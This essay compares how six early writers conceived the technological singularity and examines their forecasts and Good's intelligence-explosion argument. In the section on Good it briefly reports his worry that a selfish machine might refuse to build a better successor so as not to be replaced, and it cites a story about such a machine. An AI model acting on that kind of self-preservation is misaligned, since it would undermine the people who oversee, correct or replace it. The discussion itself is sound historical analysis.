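# Is the Technological Singularity One Idea or Several? Good, Solomonoff, Vinge, Moravec, Minsky and Tipler Compared

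## The question, the six writers and the five elements

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which machine intelligence, or technology more broadly, advances so far that human affairs no longer follow their old course. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term with a magazine column in 1983 and a paper in 1993, but several of the ideas behind it are older and first went by other names. Writers have since applied the term to machines that redesign themselves, a sudden burst of progress, a future nobody can foresee and the end of death.

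In 2026 prominent people in the AI industry began to say that the singularity had started. Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era*, reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that AI had entered the singularity. Experts disagreed about whether it had. In August van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, reported that two South African experts accepted the same test for a singularity but reached opposite conclusions. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lectured to an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok. Introducing the text of his speech, Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, wrote that it was evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity".

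The two South Africans at least agreed on what they were looking for, which is unusual. Two people who both say they believe in the singularity may agree that computers matter a great deal and disagree on nearly everything else. One might expect a program to rewrite itself into something far beyond human ability within weeks, have no idea what would follow, and assume that he will die at about eighty. The other might expect computers to improve along a smooth curve that she can draw out to 2099, with no sudden break, and plan to move her mind into one of them.

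Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature, including accelerating change, the emergence of superintelligence, a limit to prediction and the point where growth starts to slow down. He observed that many writers combine several of these, and that people often conflate things that are likely to happen at the same time but need not. This raises the question of whether the early writers were describing one thing. Six of them make a good sample because they came to the subject from different fields and wrote before the word had a settled meaning.

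### The six writers

I. J. Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician and mathematician who worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War. organism.earth's *Irving John Good* credits him with significant influence on cryptography and artificial intelligence. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton" and educating it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, and called what he expected to follow from it an "intelligence explosion".

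Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) earned a physics degree at Chicago in 1951 and attended the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. He founded algorithmic probability, a theory of prediction that gives more weight to explanations of the data that can be expressed as shorter computer programs. His contribution to this subject is a short paper, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), which laid out a series of milestones for the field, estimated their dates and gave equations for the growth that would follow.

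Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he called a 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Ten years later, he made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a NASA-sponsored symposium.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the power of computers with that of the brain in a 1978 essay and in his book *Mind Children* (1988), which also describes moving a human mind into a machine. He revised his forecasts in 1998.

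Marvin Minsky helped found the field of artificial intelligence and spent his career at MIT. His relevant writings run from a 1961 survey of the field, which Good admired, to a 1994 *Scientific American* article on whether robots would inherit the Earth. In between, he wrote an afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists the afterword among early discussions of machines that follow their instructions with bad results.

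Frank Tipler is a cosmologist at Tulane University. He wrote *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) with the astronomer John Barrow, and *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) alone. His subject is the Omega Point, the final state of a collapsing universe, in which he expects an infinite amount of computation to take place.

Of the six, only Vinge regularly used "singularity" to name a technological event. Good wrote of an "explosion", and in 1962 he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Solomonoff wrote of an "infinity point". Moravec called the coming world "postbiological" in 1988 and took up Vinge's term only in a 1999 note, which gave equations for what he called Vinge's singularity. Minsky borrowed "mind-children" from Moravec. Tipler wrote constantly about a singularity, but he meant a feature of spacetime.

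Even Vinge did not use the word "Singularity" consistently. He wrote in 1993 that superhumanity, meaning greater-than-human intelligence, was for him "the essence of the Singularity". Later in the same paper, he identified the essence as an "intellectual runaway". The first account does not imply the second, because an intelligence greater than ours could in principle appear and then stay as it was.

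### Five separable claims

Five elements cover most of what people have meant by "technological singularity". Sandberg's nine meanings would allow finer distinctions, but several of them describe shapes of growth curve that none of the six writers had in mind.

The simplest element is human-level machines, the claim that people will build a machine about as capable as a person across the intellectual tasks in question, which vary from writer to writer. A superhuman machine satisfies this element too. A person can accept this claim and still expect little to come of it. B. V. Bowden, an early promoter of computers in Britain, said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good repeated the remark as proof that very intelligent people could miss the intelligence explosion.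 A person can also expect the upheaval without the machine. One of Vinge's four routes to superhumanity was for biologists to improve the human brain.

Self-improvement means that machines design better machines, or better versions of themselves, which then do the same. A program that helps an engineer lay out one chip does not qualify, because the process has to repeat. Repetition does not guarantee speed, however. Suppose there are only so many useful facts about nature to discover, and each is harder to find than the last. Sandberg gives the equation for that case, X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is what is known, K is all that can be known and r is a growth rate. Knowledge rises exponentially at first, then flattens out as X approaches K. Machines in such a world could keep redesigning themselves for centuries, with smaller and smaller gains.

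Suddenness means that the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it takes a short time by historical standards, years or less where earlier transformations took generations. Self-improvement is the usual reason for expecting this, but Sandberg describes how progress could surprise people without it. In this scenario, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low start while human intelligence stays the same. If people are bad at distinguishing degrees of stupidity but good at distinguishing degrees of cleverness, they will notice nothing for decades and then see machines pass quickly through the human range, even though progress has not accelerated. A given writer may have meant this apparent suddenness or a real change of pace, so each case needs checking.

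Unpredictability is the claim that people living before the change cannot foresee the world after it. The claim ranges from saying that the future will be far stranger than we tend to assume to saying that no human being can say anything about it. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have held some version of it in the 1950s that did not involve thinking machines; Vinge, who quoted him, noted that he was apparently still considering ordinary progress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil takes the opposite position, expecting thinking machines but treating their arrival as predictable. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky placed him in the school that expects smooth exponential curves and so believes it can date the arrival of artificial intelligence "with fair precision".

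Immortality is the claim that technology will let individual people live without any fixed limit, whether by preserving them, by mind transfer (copying or moving a mind from the brain into a computer) or by bringing them back after death. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and Moravec wrote, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that a fast-growing culture "has a finite chance of surviving forever". Both remarks are about groups, and a species can survive forever while every member of it dies, so neither is evidence that its writer expected personal immortality. Immortality also doesn't require intelligent machines, since a drug that stopped ageing would largely achieve it.

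### What mathematicians and physicists mean by the word

Danaylov (2012) points out in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* that in everyday English a singularity is the quality of being one of a kind or strange. The technological use keeps some of that meaning, which probably helps to explain its appeal. The technical senses are more exact.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or a quantity grows without limit. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, where it is undefined, and it grows without limit as x approaches zero from above. Forecasters are interested in the case where x is time.

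A quantity that doubles every year is still finite on any future date, so exponential growth has no singularity. But if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit inside a single year, which is called a finite-time blow-up. With time t in years and a starting size of 1, the quantity is X = 1/(1 − t), which solves the equation X′ = X². It reaches 2 at half a year and 4 at three quarters, and has no value at t = 1. Sandberg reports the general rule for growth of the form X′ = gXᵠ, with g positive. Growth is exponential if the exponent φ is exactly 1 and slower than exponential if φ is below 1. If φ is above 1, the quantity reaches infinity on a definite date.

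Nothing made of matter can do this, and forecasters who use such equations generally know it. Solomonoff said of his own equations that such infinities in science usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations".

Physicists treat their singularities in much the same way. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter at the centre of a black hole collapses until its density and the curvature of spacetime increase without limit. Most physicists conclude that the theory has broken down and that a better one, which nobody yet has, is needed, rather than that an infinite density exists there. Vinge drew on this sense in his 1983 column, which compared the coming transition to the knotted spacetime at the centre of a black hole, and in 1993, when he described the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

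The singularity in physics is often confused with the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from inside which no light can escape. An observer outside never sees what happens beyond the horizon. The horizon and the singularity are different places, and the known laws of physics still work at the horizon. The claim that we cannot see past the technological singularity is therefore better compared to the horizon. It is weaker than the claim that the rules change there, since being unable to see beyond a point is no reason to think that the rules are different on the other side.

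Whether an objection holds depends on which sense of "singularity" is meant. Sandberg complained that many people dismiss the technological singularity as unphysical because they assume it requires a true mathematical infinity. That objection would be serious against anyone who predicted a literal infinity, but it does not apply to Vinge, because human models can fail without anything becoming infinite. Of the people Sandberg surveyed, Tipler was the only one who may have believed in literally infinite progress, and his singularity is the physicist's kind, at the end of the universe.

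### Three tests for a single doctrine

Views form a single doctrine if the people who hold them share a core set of beliefs that supports their other beliefs. Three tests help determine whether the six writers' views meet this standard.

One way to answer the question is to look for a shared core, an element that all six writers held. It has to be substantial. The belief that computers would become much more powerful is not enough, because people who sold computers held it too. A writer who never mentions an element has neither accepted nor rejected it, and we should not assume he held it because we think he ought to have. For this purpose, a writer holds an element only if he says so or says something that plainly commits him to it.

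Another test is whether accepting one element gives a person reason to accept the others. The answer can depend on how strongly each claim is stated. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay divides talk of the singularity into three schools, which he calls accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, and gives each a modest core claim and a strong one. He finds that the core claims support one another and that the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, someone might predict the state of the world in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman machines. That prediction contradicts both the view that such a world is absolutely unpredictable and the view that progress will speed up sharply once the machines take it over. A fair test therefore has to use each claim at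 the strength its author gave it.

The remaining test is common descent, which depends on who read whom and who took what from whom. Muehlhauser, who compiled a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, concluded that these ideas "grew and mutated and gave birth to new ideas" as they passed between people over many decades. The evidence for descent is in citations and acknowledgements, which need careful reading. For example, Good (1962) thanked Minsky as one of three editorial consultants in *The Scientist Speculates*, the anthology that contains Good's essay on artificial intelligence. This shows that the two men were in contact, but not that Minsky agreed with Good about anything.

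Ideas with a common origin do not necessarily form one doctrine, just as French and Romanian both come from Latin but are separate languages. If the six writers borrowed from one another, or overlapped two at a time, but did not all hold a substantial common core, then they had a family of ideas rather than a single doctrine.

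## What counted as a human-level machine, and when it was expected

All six writers believed that machines could match the human mind. That belief is the obvious candidate for a shared core, but they did not all have the same machine in view. Good's would far surpass every human being at every kind of thinking. Solomonoff's had only to solve problems in mathematics, science and industry about as well as a person does. Moravec's was a robot that could also find its way around a building. A computer could therefore fulfil Solomonoff's forecast without fulfilling Good's or Moravec's, and that is roughly what has happened as of the end of 2026.

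### The machines they had in mind

Under Good's 1965 definition, a machine that equalled the cleverest person alive, or beat everyone at everything except poetry, would not be ultraintelligent. But his proposed route to an ultraintelligent machine passed through human-level intelligence. In 1962 he argued that evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby, and that human forms accounted for only about a million of those years. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought anyone who managed that could probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and the equivalent of the baby Newton for a "further small percentage increase in cost".

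Machines did not gain abilities in the order that animals evolved them. When Good wrote, programs could already play draughts, which he said a small lizard was totally unable to do. Yet in 1999 Moravec was still waiting for a robot with a lizard's abilities. Good also allowed that machines might reach a limit. In that case they would retrieve information superbly, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the work would look uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such limit existed.

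Good's guesses about the hardware have proved more accurate than his dates. In 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry". He added in the same paper, in a passage reproduced on organism.earth, that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", even if its components pulsed a million times faster than the brain's. Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks that run on many processors at once.

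Solomonoff's 1985 paper contains no moment at which a machine equals a person across the board. Solomonoff set out seven milestones, the first of them already past:

- A: the 1956 Dartmouth meeting.
- B: a general theory of problem solving, covering even the kinds that we call creative in a person.
- C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself.
- D: a machine that can read almost any English text and store what it learns in a usable form.
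- E: a machine with general problem-solving ability near that of a human, in the areas for which people designed it.
- F: a machine with a capacity near that of the whole computer science community.
- G: a machine with many times that capacity.

He considered B the critical bottleneck and complained that the commercial success of expert systems was drawing graduate students away from it. Expert systems are programs that apply many stored facts about one narrow field.

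Vinge thought greater-than-human intelligence might arrive without a human-level machine. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a version of his symposium paper, listed four ways technology might produce it: computers might "wake up"; large computer networks might do so together with their users; interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users could reasonably be called superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. The last two don't require an independent artificial mind, and Vinge thought the interface route was probably much easier than building one, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". His suggestions for research included mixed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, and direct links to the brain, where he reckoned that even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients.

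Minsky's standard for a human-level machine was that it could do everything people can do, but he thought human abilities were modest. In the PBS interview *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he estimated that expertise in a field takes perhaps 20,000 fragments of knowledge or skill. People pick up only a few a day, so even the smartest person may master just four or five fields.

Tipler treated human-level machines more as a premise than as a forecast. In a passage collected in Quotewise's *Frank J. Tipler*, he called the human type of mind a product of "an extremely low level of information processing". On his view, a sufficiently large computer could therefore pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to answer typed questions as a person would, by running a program that was a minor part of its work. Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, wrote that supercomputers already had the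 brain's processing power, and that AIs and "human downloads" were "basically the same organism". This assumes that a mind is a program, so it makes no difference whether neurons or chips run it. Mutschler, in *Frank Tipler's Physical Eschatology*, brought three main charges against *The Physics of Immortality*, one of them against its strong theory of artificial intelligence, the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind rather than merely imitating one.

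### How much computing is a brain worth?

Moravec tried harder than the others to quantify "human-level". In his first attempt, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1978), he estimated that the brain was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories. One of his two calculations was based on human vision. He estimated that the visual system performs the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations on a million-pixel picture every second, whereas a PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one. The other was based on a count of 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off about a thousand times a second.

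A small computer nearly as powerful as the PDP-10 cost about $1,000 at the time, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them, which together had a thousandth of a brain's computing power. Moravec expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as manufacturers put processors into cars and washing machines, and tenfold in the five after that. A million dollars would then buy human-equivalent computing power by about 1988. If software kept pace, thinking machines would begin to appear then, and 15 years later they would be as cheap as pocket calculators.

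By Moravec's later account, in 1990 $1,000 still bought only 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second, about the speed of a PDP-10). A million dollars therefore bought roughly a thousandth of a human brain's computing power, just as he had calculated 12 years earlier.

His second estimate is the best known. He published it in *Mind Children* and summarized it in an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989), in *After Life*. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than any other major part of the nervous system and because he had spent years writing programs that did the same job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports some feature of the image, such as an edge or a movement, about ten times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out one such result. The retina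 therefore does the work of

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain was less certain. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but takes up 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chose a factor of 10,000 as a compromise, which gave him an estimate of 10 trillion instructions per second for the brain. That was 10,000 times the power of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the day, and a million times that of a typical desk computer.

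He then plotted the cost of calculation since 1900 and found that it had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a millionfold fall takes forty years, so a personal computer would match the brain in about 2028. He estimated "a little over twenty years" for a supercomputer, although his own rate gives about 27 years for a 10,000-fold gap.

Moravec's date is not very sensitive to his estimate of the brain's computing power. If he had multiplied his figure for the retina by 100,000 instead of 10,000, his estimate for the brain would have been ten times higher, but at his rate of progress that adds less than seven years. This tolerance for error is the main attraction of forecasting from an exponential trend.

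Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) did switch to 100,000 and raised the requirement to 100 trillion instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. Computers were by then doubling in power every year instead of every two, which nearly offset the higher requirement, and he now expected home computers to reach it before 2030. His requirement had risen about tenfold with each estimate since 1978, when it was around 1 trillion instructions per second.

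Moravec supported the new figure with an example from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because he gave no independent reason for a thirtieth rather than a third or a thousandth.

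Solomonoff used the same kind of reasoning with very different numbers. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million. Moravec's figures imply 10,000 supercomputers at $10 million or more apiece, or at least $100 billion. Solomonoff admitted in an afterthought that his guess might have been too low by a factor of 3 to 10, but even ten times his guess is far below Moravec's figure. He also expected costs to halve only every four years, so a thousandfold fall would take forty years instead of twenty. Their forecasts still nearly agree, because Solomonoff's implies that brain-equivalent hardware will cost $10,000 in 2025, and Moravec's implies that it will fit in a personal computer about three years later.

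### Power or organization

This arithmetic doesn't help if machines lack something other than speed. Vinge considered that possibility more than his confident tone suggests. He described an August 1992 workshop where most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believe, and that the hardware of the day might therefore be ten billion times too weak. At Moravec's 1988 rate, that gap would close in about 2059. Vinge feared that it might never close, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further progress. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought machines would become self-aware only after their hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

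Minsky's more basic objection came from his theory of the society of mind, in which a mind consists of many small problem solvers that work in parallel and communicate fairly seldom. In an interview transcribed by organism.earth, he said that the mind is "many hundreds of different kinds of computers" and that the brain did not just get bigger as fish evolved into humans. If he was right, a computer with the brain's speed but none of its organization would not be a human-level machine. Horgan reports in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* that Minsky expected the final theory of the mind to be extremely complex. One test of it would be a machine that could "start as a baby" and grow up by watching movies and playing with things. Good had also wanted to educate a baby machine, but he thought that building one would mainly take the money to scale up a machine with a lizard's intelligence.

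The disagreement affects the dates because anyone who thinks computing power is the bottleneck can estimate a date from the trend in computer prices, while someone waiting for a theory of mental organization has no comparable trend to use.

Moravec answered that researchers had never properly tested whether more computing power would help. Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, because laboratories bought cheaper machines and more people shared the money. On his scale, 1 MIPS barely matches an insect. Once programs got more power, they began to read text, recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country. Progress since 1998 mostly supports him. Engineers built today's systems by training neural networks with vastly more computing power, without first needing a complete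 theory of the mind. They also needed new network designs and training methods, so Minsky was right that faster chips alone would fail.

### Did Minsky promise a human-level machine by 1978?

Minsky probably did not make the forecast for which he is most often quoted. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, reports him predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Within months, it would educate itself to genius level and then beyond measurement. Other researchers told Darrach that the timetable was a bit wishful and asked for 15 years. The passage matters because, if accurate, it would make Minsky a believer in self-improvement and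 suddenness as well as in human-level machines.

Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the evidence in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project. The AI historians Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier report that Minsky denied the quotation at the time and wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Darrach's article is unreliable in other ways. It misspells the robot Shakey's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said that Darrach described a demonstration that nobody had given him. Darrach imagined Shakey travelling about the moon for months, but according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor.

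The denial is credible, but Minsky's account of what he had believed instead is harder to confirm. He said in 1997 that he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system would take from "four to four hundred years". The earliest evidence that Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981. Minsky did publish bold predictions. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime". The prediction to judge him by is from 1967, when he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

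### How the forecasts have fared

Solomonoff gave intervals rather than calendar dates, so dating his milestones means adding the intervals up. He thought Milestone B could take 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. C and D might then take as little as five or ten years, and E "only a few years more". If "a few" means three, E most likely falls between 1995 and 2023, with an outer limit of 2048. He also used hardware costs to estimate when F and G would arrive. Ten thousand brain-equivalents would cost $100 million in 2025, and his growth equations put G about 11 years after that.

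In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". In 1962 he gave the date as 1978 and the cost as about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he gave the time as within a few decades, and Muehlhauser found a more exact figure in the text, "c. 1994 ± 10".

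| Forecast | What was to arrive | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | A baby Newton that can design better machines | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Within a generation, about 1997 | Missed |
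| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Missed |
| Minsky according to Darrach, 1970 | A machine of average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Missed, but he denied making it |
| Moravec, 1978 | Machines that think as well as people | About 1988 | Missed |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Milestone E | Most likely 1995–2023, at the latest 2048 | Reached, close to the end of the likely range |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Milestone G | About 2036 | Open |
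| Moravec, 1988 | The brain's computing power in a personal computer | About 2028 | Reached early, on high-end machines |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Ten times that power in a home computer | Before 2030 | Roughly reached, on high-end machines |
| Moravec, 1999 | A mobile robot with human intellect | 2040 | Open |
| Tipler, undated | AIs and human downloads exploring interstellar space | 2100 | Open |

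The early forecasts failed badly, though not everyone in the field was so optimistic. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50, which has proved the most accurate forecast.

Solomonoff's predictions have the strongest claim to success. The best AI systems of late 2026 solve research problems in mathematics and programming at or above the level of human experts, which meets his Milestone E. They can also read almost any English text, which meets Milestone D. He was less successful at predicting how E would be reached. He allowed that something "superficially like" E might appear without a general theory of problem solving, but he was thinking of a Japanese project to load many expert systems into one very fast computer.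 Engineers have reached E itself without an agreed general theory.

Good's machine has not arrived, because his definition demands superiority in every intellectual activity and AI still trails skilled people in some kinds of open-ended research. Moravec's hardware forecasts look good, since a top graphics card for a home computer now performs roughly 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second. Robots have developed more slowly than he expected. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots as big as people would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage by 2010. But he was right about the order in which machines would gain abilities. In 1998 he compared advancing computers to a flood that had drowned arithmetic and was now reaching chess and theorem proving, with hand-eye coordination and social interaction among the last peaks to go under. In 1989 he had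 suggested that by 2030 robot makers would be able to buy "superb intellectual capabilities" from the conventional AI industry.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his window has four years left. He gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty. The first half of the forecast has held, but the second is hard to judge because Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence set such different standards. A machine more intelligent than any human being would be easy to recognize, but the interface route requires only that we could "reasonably" consider computer users superhumanly intelligent. Vinge already thought that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence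 test. A mathematician working with a 2026 AI system may therefore meet the interface standard today, and people who agree on the facts about AI could still disagree about whether his forecast has come true.

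## Machines that design better machines

Good expected a human-level machine to do far more than add one capable worker to a world that already has billions, because capable workers can design machines. If a machine did this better than people, it could build its own replacement, and the replacement could do the same.

### How Good arrived at the argument

Good had been working on this idea for more than a decade when he published its best-known version in 1965. That paper cites three of his earlier pieces. The first is a 1951 review of the physicist Douglas Hartree's book on calculating machines. The second, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), came out of a lecture at IBM in December 1958. In it, Good wrote that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could be "put to work designing an even better machine". He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow,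 and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, so he thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

The lecture also explains self-improvement more carefully than the 1965 paper does. Good said that a system learns if experience leads it to change its procedure for reaching a goal in a way that tends to improve the procedure. The method of making those changes is also a procedure, and he called improving this method learning of type II. A chess program that revises the value it puts on a knight is learning in the ordinary way. If it also gets better at making such revisions, it is doing type II learning. Good allowed for further types above that.

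A machine could improve without a teacher by rewarding itself whenever it found a better way of classifying its experiences, but Good noticed that it would need some way to recognize that the new classification was better. He knew of a mathematical test for simple cases, in which the things to be sorted are points that fall into clusters. For harder cases he could only suggest that the machine favour simple hypotheses.

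The third piece was the 1962 essay with the baby Newton. Once engineers had educated this machine, Good wrote, they could explain to it how it was built and have it design a bigger and much more economical successor. Medicine and other pressing fields would then advance greatly every month. He foresaw that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In 1965 he gave the same answer to a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. This may not solve the problem, because Good expected such a machine to improve itself "out of all recognition", and a machine that feared replacement might fear that too.

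Good also had a plan in case machine intelligence had a limit. Explosive progress would then have to come from "specially bred men and women", who might be greater geniuses than anyone who had ever lived. He added that the limit might last only until these people worked on the problem. His notes suggest that a limit might exist because a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, could become impossible to organize, just as some businesses and countries are too large to run well. But he found it easier to believe that human brains had stopped growing because a bigger head would make a person top-heavy, which is no obstacle to a machine. The breeding plan would at best have restarted progress slowly, because each human generation takes decades.

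### The argument step by step

The famous passage of 1965 takes up only a few lines. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine will therefore be far better than any person at designing machines.
4. It will be able to design a machine better than itself.
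5. It will do so, and each successor will design a better one in its turn.
6. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

He treated step 1 partly as a question of money. He cited another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would spend more than about a thousandth of Keynes's estimated worth to build it. He hoped that by 1980 what people and computers achieved by working closely together would encourage larger grants.

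Step 3 follows from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Step 4 needs a further reason, because it compares the machine with itself rather than with people. A fairly good reason is that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a much better designer should be able to improve on their best work, including the machine itself. This reason is weaker if people built the machine through luck or sheer computing power, since greater skill might not help much with either.

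The main gap is between steps 5 and 6. A machine that can design a better one may design one that is only slightly better, and the next improvement may be harder to find. The philosopher David Chalmers gave an example in *The Singularity* (2010), the most thorough reconstruction of Good's argument. Suppose that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence makes possible only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, which makes possible a gain of 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good said it would, but the combined gains never make any machine even 22 per cent more intelligent than the first.

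Gains of a constant size would not guarantee an explosion either. Suppose that each redesign makes the machine 10 per cent faster at design work but takes twice as much work as the one before. If the first redesign takes a year, the eleventh takes nearly 400 years. Good was therefore wrong to write that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

### Chalmers's repair

Chalmers tried to fill the gap in Good's argument. He distinguished human-level AI from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++, which is at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. He argued that human-level AI will exist within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. Each claim holds only if nothing, such as a war or a deliberate decision to stop, prevents it. Because these periods are so long, his version could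 be right even if all of Good's dates are wrong.

To get from human-level AI to AI+, Chalmers relied on what he called an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Having children isn't extendible, because parents can't get a cleverer child by doing more of the same thing. Programming and machine learning can probably be improved in this way. For the same step, Good had thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build a machine of ordinary intellectual attainments, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, but he offered no calculation to support the figure.

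The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a 10 per cent gain leads to another of at least 10 per cent, and the series no longer levels off. Chalmers acknowledged that the thesis would fail if intelligence had an upper limit, if returns diminished, or if more intelligent systems were not much better at design. He still thought it plausible, because fairly small differences among people seem to have large effects. Alan Turing's mind was not very different from an average one, but Turing helped to invent the computer, and the average person has designed nothing of comparable importance.

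The example of Turing is less helpful than it looks, because he worked on computers when almost nobody else did and many of the basic results had not yet been found. Someone equally gifted who joined a chip company today would be one of thousands of engineers working on much narrower problems.

Chalmers expected "obstacles of motivation rather than obstacles of capacity". People might decide against building the next machine, or the machines might not be motivated to build it. He therefore mainly doubted step 5, where Good had put his selfish machine.

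### Does each improvement get harder to find?

Diminishing returns are central to the philosopher David Thorstad's argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. He cited economists who found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also noted that enormous increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance, for instance at chess. Thorstad was arguing against the strong claim that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. His evidence is much weaker against the idea that machines will become somewhat more intelligent than us and then improve more slowly.

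An editor of the anthology containing Good's 1962 essay raised an early form of this objection in a bracketed note at the end of the essay. The editor wrote that some problems might be so hard that even an excellent artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, where many of the best scientists had worked for decades without decisive results. The example is a poor one because psychical phenomena may not exist, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

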